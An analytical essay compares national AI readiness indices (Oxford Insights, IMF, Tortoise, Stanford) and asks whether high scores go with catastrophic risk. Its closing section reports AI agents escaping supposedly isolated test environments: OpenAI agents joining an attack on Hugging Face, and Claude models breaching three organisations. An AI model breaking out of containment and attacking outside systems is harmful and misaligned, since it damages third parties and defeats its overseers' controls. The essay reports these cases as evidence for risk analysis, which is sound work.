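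In the middle of the ranking, differences in capability easily outweigh differences in Resilience. The United Arab Emirates and Kenya have nearly the same scores for Policy Capacity and Governance. Kenya scores 70.74 for Resilience and the Emirates only 43.15, below the global average of 48 that Iida and colleagues report. But the Emirates rank 19th overall and Kenya 68th, because the Emirates have far more AI infrastructure, a larger AI industry and more AI in government. If the Emirates matched Denmark on Resilience, they would gain 4.7 points and rise to 13th.

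In the new edition, Oxford Insights also stopped weighting all pillars equally. Resilience, the new pillar for AI's risks, counts for 10% of the score, less than most of the others. If all six pillars had equal weights, Resilience would count for 16.7%, Denmark would rise from 11th to fifth, and China would fall from eighth to 12th.

Oxford Insights could defend this choice, because a government without computing power or skilled people has few ways to use AI for the public's benefit, however well it monitors the risks. The definition of AI Infrastructure also requires only "adequate" compute, which suggests that beyond some point more compute shouldn't raise a country's score. But the report doesn't specify that point, and the United States outscores every other country on the pillar by more than 13 points.

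The criticism of the older editions therefore applies only partly to this one. Oxford Insights no longer treats AI capability as good in itself, and a government can gain points by preparing for harm. But more capability still raises the score, and raises it more than better protection does.

### What the index measures about frontier developers

None of the six pillar definitions mentions companies that build frontier AI. In a note at the front of the report, the chief executive of Oxford Insights expects a clearer division in 2026 between "model makers", the few countries able to build cutting-edge AI, and "model takers", which have to manage its effects. The index nevertheless scores both groups on the same scale.

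The Resilience pillar mainly concerns how well a country manages AI's effects at home, not how much danger its companies might create for everyone else, which limits its usefulness to anyone interested in catastrophic risk. Iceland scores 76.53, almost as much as the United States. That may be a fair comparison of how well each society could cope with AI, but the United States, unlike Iceland, is home to companies that train some of the world's most powerful models.

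In their report, Iida and colleagues describe California's SB 53 of 2025 as the first regulation of frontier AI developers in the United States, with requirements on risk monitoring and transparency, protection for whistleblowers and fines of up to $1 million. They also report that American AI policy has moved away from ethical safeguards and towards keeping a competitive edge. The report doesn't list the 69 indicators, so readers can't tell whether either development changed the American score.

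The researchers seem to have looked beyond whether a strategy exists. In sub-Saharan Africa, for example, they found that 13 countries had committed in their strategies to monitoring AI risks, but only four had a detailed method for assessing them. Stanford's indicator for national strategies is yes-or-no, so it can't show this difference.

Kenya is the only country in the region that belongs to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of public bodies that study and test AI systems. It also ranks 18th in the world for Resilience, far ahead of Nigeria and South Africa, which score 42.66 and 40.81. Membership may have earned Kenya points, though its high score could have other causes. With Nigeria's Resilience score, Kenya would lose 2.8 points overall and fall about four places. If membership does count, the index rewards taking part in AI safety work, which is useful but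 differs from checking what a particular company does before it releases a model.

### Why China's rank changed within a month

Oxford Insights published the 2025 edition of its index in December 2025 and replaced it in January 2026 because some scores and ranks were wrong. According to Cruz, China was sixth in the original version with 75.55 points. In the corrected version, its pillar scores give a slightly higher total of 76.27, but it ranks eighth because other countries gained more.

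South Korea moved the other way, from eighth to fifth, and is about 0.6 points ahead of China in the corrected ranking. The Asia Business Daily had reported the original result, with China ahead, in *Policy Leadership but Infrastructure Falls Short... Korea's AI Readiness Overtaken by China* (2025). Hankins and colleagues also corrected the 2023 edition, reissuing it two weeks after its release.

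Small corrections can have such effects because the scores are close together. Only two points separate the United Kingdom in third place from Australia in ninth. The gap between sixth and eighth place is probably too small to show a difference in readiness.

China's position also depends heavily on Public Sector Adoption, where it scores 49.02. With a score of 80, it would overtake France and come second overall. Iida and colleagues believe the ranking understates China's capabilities because outsiders have limited access to information about its government projects and use of AI. The low score may therefore partly reflect a lack of evidence rather than low use of AI in government.

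The same problem makes China's progress hard to judge. China rose 15 places from 23rd in 2024, and Iida and colleagues attribute the rise to growing evidence of what the country can do. But Oxford Insights replaced the index's question, pillars and weights between the two editions, so part of the rise may come from the new method.

### The IMF's AI Preparedness Index

The IMF's index has four components: digital infrastructure, human capital, technological innovation and legal frameworks. The IMF averages the indicators within each component, then averages the four components with equal weight.

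The IMF says its index concerns preparedness to adopt AI "rather than … invention leadership". It chose this focus so it could compare all economies, most of which have no prospect of building a frontier model. It also acknowledges that preparedness is hard to measure because nobody yet knows exactly which institutions an economy needs to use AI widely.

This makes the index a poor example of a ranking that pushes countries to develop frontier AI. Estonia can rank fifth without a large AI industry. If the United States stopped training frontier models but its businesses kept using existing ones, its score might barely change. The innovation component could fall if the halt reduced research, but much of the infrastructure, education and law that the index measures would remain.

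The index rewards the ability to spread AI through an economy, and it may also reward being rich. Levy Yeyati found a correlation of 0.70 between its innovation component and GDP per person, compared with 0.59 for Oxford Insights' measure of innovation and 0.01 for Stanford's measure of research and development. Wealthy countries may well be better prepared, but a poor country could struggle to tell from its score whether it needs better AI policy or more money.

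The component on law is the closest the index comes to measuring safeguards. *Gen-AI* (2024), the IMF staff paper that introduced the index, calls this component Regulation and Ethics. In March 2024, the IMF corrected the name of one of the component's indicators from "overall governance" to "government effectiveness", which describes how well a state works in general. An effective state is more likely to enforce any AI rules it has, but one with no AI rules could still score well on this indicator.

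The staff paper is about AI and the future of work, including effects on employment and income. In that context, a country is unprepared if its workers lose their jobs without finding new ones, or if its businesses fall behind. Levy Yeyati therefore reads the index as a measure of social protection, flexible labour markets and adaptable regulation. Those things matter even if AI never causes a catastrophe, and a study of employment can reasonably leave out catastrophic risk. But a minister would be wrong to cite a high score as proof that the country is prepared for AI in every respect.

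The criticism that capability counts as an unqualified good applies only partly to the IMF index. Better infrastructure and more innovation always raise a country's score, and no component specifically measures AI safety. But the index rewards the ability to absorb a technology that will probably arrive anyway, and half of the score comes from people's skills and the legal framework.

### Tortoise's Global AI Index

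Tortoise's index resembles Stanford's more than the other two do. It measures "AI capacity", which Raconteur's *The race for AI supremacy* describes as a country's ability to contribute to the AI boom and profit from it. Tortoise launched the index in 2019 and published the fifth edition on 19 September 2024. Levy Yeyati was still using an 83-country edition in November 2025, which suggests Tortoise had not replaced it by then.

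The 2024 edition of Tortoise's index uses 122 indicators from 24 data sources, according to IP Wave's *Who is Leading Global AI* (2024). Tortoise sorts them into three pillars (Implementation, Innovation and Investment), which it divides into seven sub-pillars. The weights below come from another IP Wave blog post and apparently belong to the 2023 edition, so the 2024 weights may differ.

| Pillar | Sub-pillars and their weights | Pillar total |
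|---|---|---|
| Implementation | Talent 15%, Infrastructure 11%, Operating Environment 6% | 32% |
| Innovation | Research 26%, Development 14% | 40% |
| Investment | Commercial 24%, Government Strategy 4% | 28% |

None of the seven sub-pillars is named for safety. Laws and regulation fall under Operating Environment, which also covers public opinion about AI. Puerta Pereira also finds that the index covers governance, but governance has little weight. Even if every Operating Environment indicator measured safeguards, they could contribute at most 6 of the 100 points, compared with 50 for Research and Commercial together.

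In *Global AI Index*, Cesareo and White define Government Strategy as the depth of a government's commitment to AI, as seen in its spending and national strategies. A government could raise this score by paying for data centres, but funding a safety regulator would raise it only if Tortoise counts that spending.

IP Wave reports that Tortoise, like Stanford's team, gives less weight to indicators with incomplete data. The ranking then relies less on guesses, but hard-to-measure subjects such as AI oversight also count for less.

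### Scale and intensity

Tortoise combines measures of scale and intensity. Scale is a country's total AI capacity, and intensity is that capacity relative to its population and the size of its economy (SecurityInformed, 2024). Suppose one country has 300 million people and 3,000 AI companies, while another has 5 million people and 100 AI companies. The larger country has thirty times as many companies, but the smaller one has 20 per million people compared with 10, so its intensity relative to population is twice as high.

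Using both scale and intensity gives small countries a chance to do well, which a count of companies alone would not. Intensity is also useful for judging how far AI has changed a country's economy. For catastrophic risk, however, scale usually matters more, because a large population doesn't make a country's dangerous models any safer. A small country with many AI companies per person may also have none at the frontier.

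Changes in coverage and method also make Tortoise's rankings harder to compare over time. In 2024, Tortoise expanded its index from 62 countries to 83 and introduced new indicators. The United Arab Emirates rose that year from 28th to 20th overall, from 34th to 12th for research and from 39th to ninth for development, according to Middle East AI News' *Saudi Arabia ranks 1st for government strategy in Global AI Index 2024* (2024). Some of this may reflect real growth, but rises of 22 and 30 places in a single year are so large that the new indicators probably contributed.

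Tortoise gives almost all of its index's weight to AI capacity. It could respond to critics, much as Stanford HAI can, that capacity is all it measures, and investors or researchers may have good reasons to want that information. But in the talk *Brainstorm AI Singapore 2024* (2024), one of the people behind the index welcomed policymakers' use of it to inform their national AI strategies, and an index used for that purpose needs to cover more than capacity. The criticism that an index treats capability as an unqualified good therefore applies more to Tortoise than to the IMF or the 2025 edition of Oxford Insights.

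## Whether compute, talent and adoption make a country safer or more dangerous

Most of these rankings give points for compute, talent and AI adoption, though they weight them differently. Each can help a dangerous project or help prevent one. The effect on catastrophic risk also depends on what an index counts, since the supercomputers that earn points are often not used to train frontier AI.

### What the Top500 list counts as compute

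Stanford's tool takes the number and combined speed of a country's supercomputers from the Top500, a twice-yearly list of the world's fastest machines. To get on the list, owners submit their machine's score on LINPACK, a test of how fast it solves linear equations.

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) argue in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* that the TOP500 list is a poor guide to AI performance, partly because its LINPACK benchmark requires 64-bit numbers, while AI mostly runs on less precise 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. Microsoft's Eagle is only about a quarter faster than Japan's Fugaku on LINPACK, but almost seven times as fast with 8-bit numbers, because Fugaku has no AI chips.

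The second reason is that submission is voluntary. Cloud companies would have to take their machines off paying work to run the test, and many prefer not to show competitors how large their systems are. Chinese owners stopped submitting in 2022, presumably to avoid scrutiny and American sanctions. Some scientific machines are missing too. The Next Platform (2025) reports that the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois boycotts the list.

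In June 2026, LineShine, a Chinese machine in Shenzhen, took first place on the TOP500 list of supercomputers. It is 22% faster on LINPACK than El Capitan, the American machine it displaced, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). But it has no AI chips, and it is less than half as fast as El Capitan on a test that allows less precise numbers. LineShine kept first place in November, when only 27 machines on the list were new, the fewest ever (TOP500, 2026).

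Epoch AI tracks AI data centres instead, using satellite images and building permits. By its estimates, the largest is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, with the computing power of almost 1.5 million H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip. Its theoretical top speed is nearly 190 times the speed LineShine reached with less precise numbers. Machines don't reach their theoretical top speed in practice, but even at a third of it, Colossus 2 would be about 60 times as fast as LineShine. None of the top five data centres in Epoch AI's ranking is in the top ten of the Top500.

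The two sources also give different impressions of China. A Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has only about 7% of the AI computing capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Pilz and colleagues put China's share of AI supercomputing at 15% and America's at 75%, with Britain, Germany and Japan far behind.

These figures are incomplete. Pilz and colleagues estimate that their data cover only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputing. Epoch AI put its own coverage at 44% in September 2026, and Globaia's *The Build-out* counts just three Chinese sites among the 86 that Epoch AI then tracked. Power capacity estimates for single sites are also rough, falling within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

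The choice of source affects the scores. Under the weights in Stanford's 2024 edition, LineShine alone could raise China's total by up to 2 points. The capacity indicator is worth 4.6 points, and LineShine has 46% of the combined speed of the four American machines in the top ten. The actual gain would be smaller, because the United States has more machines further down the list. Colossus 2 would add nothing to the American score unless its owner submitted a result.

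A government could gain points in Stanford's tool by buying a supercomputer for weather forecasts, which complicates the complaint that the tool rewards compute for frontier AI. Fattorini and colleagues plan to collect more data on infrastructure, including data centres. That would make the tool more accurate but also strengthen the incentive its critics object to.

### Training and testing on the same chips

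Compute raises catastrophic risk most directly when a company uses it to train a model more capable than any previous one. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and Epoch AI notes that larger sites make it easier to train more capable models. Greater capability isn't always dangerous, but the compute used to train a model adds to the risk if that model can help someone design a pathogen.

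Safety work needs compute too. University researchers have long examined AI systems independently, but Pilz and colleagues find that renting more than a few thousand chips, even briefly, is often too expensive for these researchers, so they have to study smaller and weaker models. Companies' share of AI supercomputing grew from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. A public cluster for independent testers would help close this gap, and other researchers could use it to develop vaccines or find weaknesses in software before attackers do.

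Suppose a government buys 10,000 AI chips so that universities can test whether new models help with biological weapons. Two years later, it leases the chips to a company that trains such models. The country has the same amount of compute, but that compute may now increase risk instead of reducing it.

A data centre's owner is often not its user. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner of Colossus 1 and Anthropic as its user. Operators can also split a data centre among several users, so training and testing may happen there at the same time.

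National totals also don't show who controls the chips. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, so a government may get points for machines it doesn't control. Customers can also rent computing power from abroad, so a data centre in Malaysia would count towards Malaysia's total even if all its customers were foreign.

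Large data centres are hard to hide, which is one advantage for safety. Pilz and colleagues suggest that governments could require companies to report their computing capacity, and that knowing where compute is could make it easier to verify future international agreements on AI. This advantage would shrink if companies spread training over many sites, which the researchers think power shortages may force them to do.

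### Talent

One of Stanford's LinkedIn indicators counts people as AI talent if they list AI skills on their profile or work in an AI-related occupation. Another compares how common AI skills are in a country with a benchmark such as the global average, adjusting for people's occupations.

Neither talent indicator measures what people work on. A researcher who makes a model better at chemistry counts the same as one who tries to stop it from helping poisoners, although the second researcher's papers might earn points under Responsible AI.

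Adding capability researchers can lead to AI with dangerous abilities sooner. Additional safety researchers can find faults that developers missed, and a regulator needs its own experts to judge what companies tell it. However, capability and safety work are hard to separate. Teaching models to follow instructions more reliably makes accidents less likely, but it may also make the models more useful to criminals and more profitable to develop, so even an index that counted safety researchers separately would have trouble classifying the people who do this work.

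Stanford measures the net migration of AI specialists per 10,000 LinkedIn members. Migration alone can't increase the number of specialists in the world, because every arrival in one country is a departure from another.

When specialists move between countries, the points lost and gained don't cancel out in the same way. Suppose 100 specialists move from Ruritania, which has 10 million LinkedIn members, to Freedonia, which has 500,000. Ruritania loses about 0.1 specialists per 10,000 members and Freedonia gains about 2, on an indicator where the highest and lowest countries are 5 apart.

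| | Change per 10,000 members | Change in indicator score | Change in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruritania | −0.1 | −2 | −0.04 |
| Freedonia | +2.0 | +40 | +0.9 |

Freedonia gains about twenty times as many points as Ruritania loses, although the world has no more specialists than before. Small countries can therefore improve their scores considerably by recruiting abroad.

The move may still change the level of risk, depending on which jobs the 100 specialists leave and take, but Freedonia gains the same 0.9 points in every case. Risk probably rises if they leave a public testing body to train frontier models, and it probably falls if they leave a careless developer for a careful one.

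### Adoption in hospitals and power grids

Adoption covers very different uses of AI. When a hospital uses AI to read X-rays and a doctor checks every result, mistakes may harm patients, but they won't kill millions of people. Earlier diagnoses may also save many lives.

Suppose a country's electricity companies let AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, switch power lines and restart plants. The agents may respond to a storm faster than human staff. But if all the companies use the same model, a single flaw or successful attack could cut off power across the country at once. Staff who have not run the grid by hand for years might then struggle to take over. A survey that asks organisations whether they use AI would record the same answer for the hospital and the electricity companies.

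The agents could also make the grid safer. A company that has used them for years knows how they fail and can have them look for weaknesses in its own systems. If attackers have similar agents, a company that refuses to use any may be easier to break into. Much depends on whether staff can overrule the agents and still practise running the grid without them, and whether the companies rely on different models. This case is invented, but it shows why we can't judge from the number of users alone whether adoption makes a country safer or more dangerous.

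Adoption in one country can also affect risk in others. Pilz and colleagues argue that the growth of AI compute relied on the industry's rising economic importance and also contributed to it. Customers in a country that trains no frontier models may therefore help pay for training elsewhere. It is unknown how much of the growth in training depends on any one country's customers.

### Adoption rankings by companies that sell AI

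Stanford left out business adoption because it found too little survey data, but some AI companies now publish country comparisons based on their own usage data.

Microsoft's "National AI Leaderboard" ranks economies by the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in a given period. The company estimates this share from anonymised data on the use of its own products, adjusted for its market share, internet access and population. In Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), the United Arab Emirates leads with 70.1%, followed by Singapore with 63.4% and Norway with 48.6%. The United States, which comes first in Stanford's ranking, is 21st with 31.3%.

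The ranking would probably miss the hospital and the electricity companies. It covers only certain AI websites and apps, not AI built into other software, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026). It counts a student who asks a chatbot for a recipe but not an agent that controls a power plant through the company's own software. Some countries also have too little data for an estimate, so Microsoft gives them their region's average. A rise in adoption in one of those countries might not show up.

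The share of people who use AI is a poor measure of how much they let it do. That share rose worldwide from 15.1% in the first half of 2025 to 17.8% in the first quarter of 2026. In roughly the same period, the number of accepted code changes associated with AI agents on GitHub, Microsoft's platform for software projects, grew from 83,000 a month to 2.3 million. Microsoft publishes both figures but ranks countries only by their share of users. The number of code changes is more relevant to catastrophic risk because it reflects work that people hand over to AI, though most of these changes are probably harmless.

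Anthropic's Economic Index is based on conversations with Claude. The United States, India, Japan, the United Kingdom and South Korea lead in total use, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India Ranks Among Top Claude Users But Anthropic Flags Widening AI Divide*. India accounts for 5.8% of use on Claude.ai, according to Anthropic's brief on the country, but it has more than a sixth of the world's people, so its use per person is well below average. Microsoft's and Anthropic's rankings differ partly because Microsoft measures the share of people who use AI, while Anthropic measures total use of its own product.

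In its January report, Anthropic (2026) also measured how complex users' tasks were, how much autonomy they gave Claude, and whether they used it for work, study or personal purposes. These measures are more informative about possible risks than a count of users. However, they depend on Claude's own answers to questions about the conversations, and they leave out people who use other companies' models.

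Microsoft and Anthropic both profit when AI adoption grows, so neither has much reason to ask whether a country might be using AI too much or in the wrong places. Microsoft writes that the United States "finally started to move up the national rankings", as though a higher rank were plainly better, and promotes its programming tool GitHub Copilot in the same report. Anthropic's brief on India mentions "significant opportunities to expand access".

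That doesn't make their figures false, and few others have such data. Microsoft publishes its country estimates and a technical paper on its method, and it acknowledges that no single metric is perfect. Both companies warn that unequal adoption could widen the gap between rich and poor countries, a concern that people with no commercial interest in AI may share.

### Differential technological development

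In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described what he called differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he argued that most important technologies will be invented eventually if research continues, but that people can influence the order in which they arrive.

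In *Differential Technology Development* (2022), Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues distinguish three kinds of technology that reduce risk. Safety technologies make a dangerous technology less harmful, as when developers train a model to refuse requests for help with pathogens. Defensive technologies, such as vaccines, protect people without changing the source of the danger. Substitutes, such as a specialised medical model used in place of a more dangerous general one, provide similar benefits at lower risk.

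An example with invented numbers shows why the order matters. A country divides its compute and researchers between two projects. One develops AI that could help design a pathogen, and the other develops a defence against it. With 50 units of input each, the first takes three years and the second takes two. More input speeds up the research in proportion. Once the defence is developed, laboratories and hospitals need another three years to install it, and extra researchers can't shorten that.

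| | Input for AI | Input for defence | Total input | Dangerous AI arrives | Defence is in place | Time without defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50 | 50 | 100 | Year 3 | Year 5 | 2 years |
| Twice the input | 100 | 100 | 200 | Year 1.5 | Year 4 | 2.5 years |
| Same total, divided differently | 25 | 75 | 100 | Year 6 | Year 4.3 | None |

An index that counts inputs would score the second case highest, although people are unprotected for longest in that case. It would score the first and third cases the same, although only the third avoids the danger.

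The result depends on installation taking three years. If the country could halve that time as well, doubling all the inputs would shorten the unprotected period from two years to one. There is therefore reason to welcome more of every input if safeguards speed up as easily as capabilities, but reason to worry if laws, inspections and public health work take a fixed time.

If a rival develops the dangerous AI in year 3 whatever the first country does, the third case leaves 1.3 years without a defence. That is still better than two years, so investing in defence can help even a country that can't slow anyone else down.

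The principle is difficult to apply because many tools can be used for both attack and defense. A system that finds weaknesses in software protects hospitals if they get it first and repair their systems, but endangers them if criminals do. Sandbrink and colleagues acknowledge that the approach requires predicting which technologies will matter and influencing when they are developed, but they consider both possible in some cases.

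More detailed usage data don't necessarily solve the problem. According to Chiang's *The Geography of AI*, a summary of Anthropic's research, about 5% of the traffic from businesses that build on Claude goes to developing and evaluating AI systems. That category combines building AI with testing it, the two activities that most need to be separated to apply the principle.

### The case for counting inputs as good

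The best argument for rewarding compute, talent and adoption is that they can improve people's lives. Pilz and colleagues credit growth in compute with advances in predicting protein structures, which can help researchers develop medicines. A hospital with too few radiologists could treat patients sooner if it had a good diagnostic system, so delaying such systems would harm patients' health as well as cost money.

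The evidence on growth is less clear. Software developers worldwide uploaded code to GitHub 78% more often in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, though this doesn't show that software got better. The number of software developers employed in the United States rose by 8.5% in 2025. Microsoft considers these figures consistent with the view that AI increases demand for programmers, but says it is too early to know the full effect on jobs.

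The argument for treating AI inputs as good is strongest for countries that train no frontier models. Microsoft attributes low adoption in poorer regions to a lack of electricity, internet access and digital skills. Improving all three would probably help health and education there a great deal while raising catastrophic risk very little, so an index that measures development can reasonably count them as good.

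The case for rewarding compute, talent and adoption is weaker for the few countries with frontier developers. The benefits of a new model may go largely to its developer's country and customers, while a pathogen designed with its help could kill people anywhere. A national score that counts only the benefits would then leave out most of the possible harm. Benefits and risks also both depend on how people use the inputs, so a count of chips or specialists measures either only indirectly.

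Of the three, compute has the clearest case for increasing catastrophic risk, but only where companies use it to train more capable models faster than safeguards improve. Compute used for testing and defence tends to reduce that risk, and one can't tell from the Top500 which use a country favours. The effect of talent depends on the work people do, so one can't say whether migration makes the world as a whole safer without knowing which jobs people left and took. Adoption has almost no effect on the risk in cases like the hospital's X-ray system, but increases it where a power grid can't run without its AI agents. It can reduce the risk where operators use AI to repair weaknesses and can still manage without it.

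## Whether a high score goes with greater catastrophic risk

The effect of compute, talent and adoption depends on how people use them, so a high score alone is not a sign of danger. The claim that high-scoring countries contribute more to catastrophic risk needs a longer argument:

1. A country's score rises with its frontier activity, meaning the work of building and releasing frontier AI.
2. Frontier activity adds to catastrophic risk.
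3. Safeguards do not grow enough to offset the added risk.
4. High-scoring countries therefore tend to add more to catastrophic risk than low-scoring ones.

Readers can check the first step against the rankings, but the next two are much harder to test because nobody has measured catastrophic risk directly.

### The risk a country creates and the risk it suffers

The argument is about the danger a country creates for the world, not the danger its own people face. Suppose two countries have 50 million people each, and only one has a frontier developer. Each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that someone uses the developer's model to start a pandemic. The developer's country has excellent hospitals and would lose 1% of its people, while 3% of the 8 billion people elsewhere would die.

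| | Average deaths a year at home | Average deaths a year worldwide from its AI |
|---|---|---|
| Country with the developer | 500 | 240,500 |
| Country without a developer | 1,500 | 0 |

An index of preparedness would rightly rank the developer's country higher, since its people are safer, even though that country creates all of the risk. A country can therefore score high on the IMF's index or Oxford Insights' Resilience pillar whether it creates a great deal of risk or none.

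### Whether scores rise with frontier activity

In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts grade nine leading AI companies on safety. Four are American (Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI, also called SpaceXAI), three are Chinese (Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai), one is French (Mistral), and one is a Google subsidiary based in Britain (Google DeepMind). If this list is a fair guide to where frontier developers are, only four of the 36 countries in Stanford's ranking have any.

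Those four countries came first, second, third and sixth in Stanford's 2024 edition. The chance that four countries picked at random from the 36 would all be in the top six is about 1 in 3,900. Part of the match is built in, because Stanford awards points for notable models and foundation models. But that is the first premise, and it holds at the top of Stanford's index.

It holds less well for other indices. Levy Yeyati lists the ranks of several countries, including Estonia, which has none of the nine companies.

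| Index | United States | China | United Kingdom | Estonia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 1 | 2 | 3 | 32 |
| Tortoise | 1 | 2 | 4 | 32 |
| Oxford Insights (2023 edition) | 1 | 23 | 5 | 21 |
| IMF | 3 | 29 | 12 | 5 |

On the IMF's index, Estonia ranks 24 places above China, one of the two countries with the most frontier AI activity. Someone using the index to find those countries would miss China.

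Even in Stanford's ranking, the premise has little bearing on the 32 countries without any of the nine companies. India had almost as many points as the United Kingdom in the 2024 edition, mostly because of its research and its software projects. The United Arab Emirates, in fifth place, is a borderline case, since Fattorini and colleagues credit it with a significant number of notable models. For most of the others, a few more points may come only from more conference papers or a new law. These countries can still add to the risk indirectly, for instance as customers of frontier developers, but their scores don't measure that.

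A high per capita score in Stanford's ranking is not a sign that a country creates more catastrophic risk. Luxembourg leads that ranking but almost certainly isn't the most dangerous country in it, and none of the nine companies is based there. Its points come mainly from the Economy, Policy and Governance, and Infrastructure pillars. Luxembourg also comes third in Stanford's sub-index of economic competitiveness, with 26.25 points to China's 27.09, because several indicators in it are rates, such as the share of AI specialists among LinkedIn members.

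The argument is stronger for absolute totals, but these depend heavily on the size of the country. A country with ten times as many people and the same habits will have about ten times as many AI papers, start-ups, social media posts and bakeries, so even a count of bakeries might well correlate with the number of notable models. Country size is a confounder because it can raise both the score and the amount of frontier work without either causing the other.

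In Levy Yeyati's regressions, income per person and a marker for Latin American countries together explain less than 3% of the variation in Stanford's scores, compared with 43% for the IMF's. He did not test whether the size of the whole economy explains the scores. The ideal test would compare countries of similar size with and without frontier developers, but four countries with developers are too few.

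Confounding undermines the inference that a smaller country becomes more dangerous whenever its score goes up, but it doesn't reduce the risk from large countries. If the United States trains dangerous models, the danger is the same whether its size or its policies explain them.

### A simple model of risk

The other two premises are easier to discuss with a formula:

risk = hazard × (1 − share prevented)

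Hazard is the harm a country's frontier activity would cause without safeguards, and the share prevented is the fraction of that harm that safeguards prevent. The units are arbitrary and the numbers are invented.

| | Hazard | Share prevented | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 40 | 50% | 20 |
| More frontier activity, better safeguards | 80 | 70% | 24 |
| The same activity, safeguards that just keep up | 80 | 75% | 20 |
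| The same activity, still better safeguards | 80 | 80% | 16 |

Governance has improved in the second row, with safeguards stopping 70% of the harm instead of 50%. But risk has still risen by a fifth. An index that gave points for both AI capacity and safeguards would raise the country's score on both counts despite the higher risk.

Each time the hazard doubles, the share that safeguards miss has to halve to keep the risk the same. A country that initially prevents 50% of the potential harm would have to prevent 75% after one doubling, 87.5% after two, and nearly 94% after three. Each increase is smaller than the last, but the remaining dangers may be the hardest to stop.

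The amount of hazard can also matter more than the quality of the safeguards. A country with a hazard of 5 and no safeguards has a risk of 5, far lower than the risk of 24 for the better-governed country in the second row.

The risk model treats hazard and prevention as separate, although a more capable AI model may help to find and repair weaknesses. It also combines different dangers in one number, which could hide that a country is good at keeping its AI models away from terrorists but bad at keeping control of them.

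### Whether frontier activity adds to risk

The best evidence for the second premise is what recent models can do. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic's Mythos system found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and browsers. It also wrote working exploits for them without human guidance, for as little as $50 a run. Such a tool can help attackers as well as defenders. In June 2026, Anthropic released a successor, Fable 5, with additional safeguards, and within days the US Commerce Department ordered it suspended on national security grounds.

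The absence of an AI catastrophe so far is weak evidence that the risk is low. If the chance of a catastrophe were 1% a year, there would still be a 97% chance of going three years without one. The absence of a catastrophe rules out a very high risk, but the risk could still be one that most people would consider unacceptable.

Counts of smaller accidents also don't show whether a high score goes with greater catastrophic risk. Stanford HAI reports that the AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. Human editors choose the entries, mostly from English-language media, and greater use of AI could produce more incidents even if each use had become safer. The totals also depend heavily on the counting method. A count for 2024 based on the OECD's automated monitor had reached 7,979 by October, 34 times the database's figure for the whole year. Most of these incidents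 would also be far too small to count as catastrophic.

A more serious objection is that the work might move elsewhere. Suppose the country in the model with a hazard of 80 and 70% prevention stops all frontier activity, and half of it moves to a country that prevents only 30%. The world's risk rises from 80 × 0.3 = 24 to 40 × 0.7 = 28. If only a quarter moves, the risk falls to 14. With these numbers, stopping reduces the world's risk if less than about 43% of the activity moves.

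So a country's activity can be dangerous even though the world would be no safer if that country alone stopped. The second premise is plausible as an account of where danger comes from, but whether it also holds for how much risk a country adds depends on what other countries would do in its place, which the scores don't measure.

### Whether safeguards keep up

The Future of Life Institute's grades are the most direct evidence on the third premise. Eight of the nine companies graded in summer 2026 had also been graded in winter 2025. Between the two, the grades of OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek fell, Meta's rose, and the other three stayed the same. On existential safety, which covers plans for preventing the most extreme harms, Anthropic and OpenAI did best with a D+, Google DeepMind got a D, and the other six companies failed.

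The experts also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped their pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a danger limit. Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have since backed the option of a pause, but only if several companies in several countries stop at the same time.

These grades are limited evidence because the institute campaigns on large-scale risks and chose the indicators itself. It also added indicators on safety incidents and military use between the two editions, so a grade could fall without any safety practice getting worse. The experts did see progress. Five of the companies had published or updated fuller safety frameworks, though some of these lacked measurable limits and independent audits.

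Stanford HAI's 2026 report similarly finds that the infrastructure for responsible AI is growing but "not keeping pace with the speed of AI deployment". The share of businesses without a responsible AI policy fell from 24% to 11% in 2025, and more countries have set up AI safety institutes. But the average transparency score of foundation model developers fell from 58 to 40. Most of these measures concern ordinary business use, so they are only loosely related to catastrophic risk.

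Nobody can put this evidence into the model, because a C+ doesn't correspond to a share of harm prevented. The evidence tends to support the third premise, since capabilities have grown quickly while safety grades have mostly stayed flat or fallen, but it rests largely on the judgement of seven experts.

The top-ranked country can have better safeguards than its rivals and still create more risk. On the institute's scale, which runs from 0 to 4.3, the four American companies average 1.73 and the three Chinese companies 0.74. But the United States also does more frontier work, and produced about four times as many notable models as China in 2023. If hazard were proportional to the number of notable models and China prevented 40% of its hazard, the United States would have to prevent 85% of its own to create no more risk than China. This is only an illustration, because the number of models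 is a crude measure of hazard.

### Accidents and pauses at American laboratories in 2026

Events in the United States in the summer of 2026 are relevant to both premises. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. The research organisation METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents joined the attack. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations in misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

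Neither event was a catastrophe, but they support the second premise because the models did real damage outside the tests while their developers were trying to measure how dangerous the models were. They also support the third premise because the isolation meant to contain the models failed.

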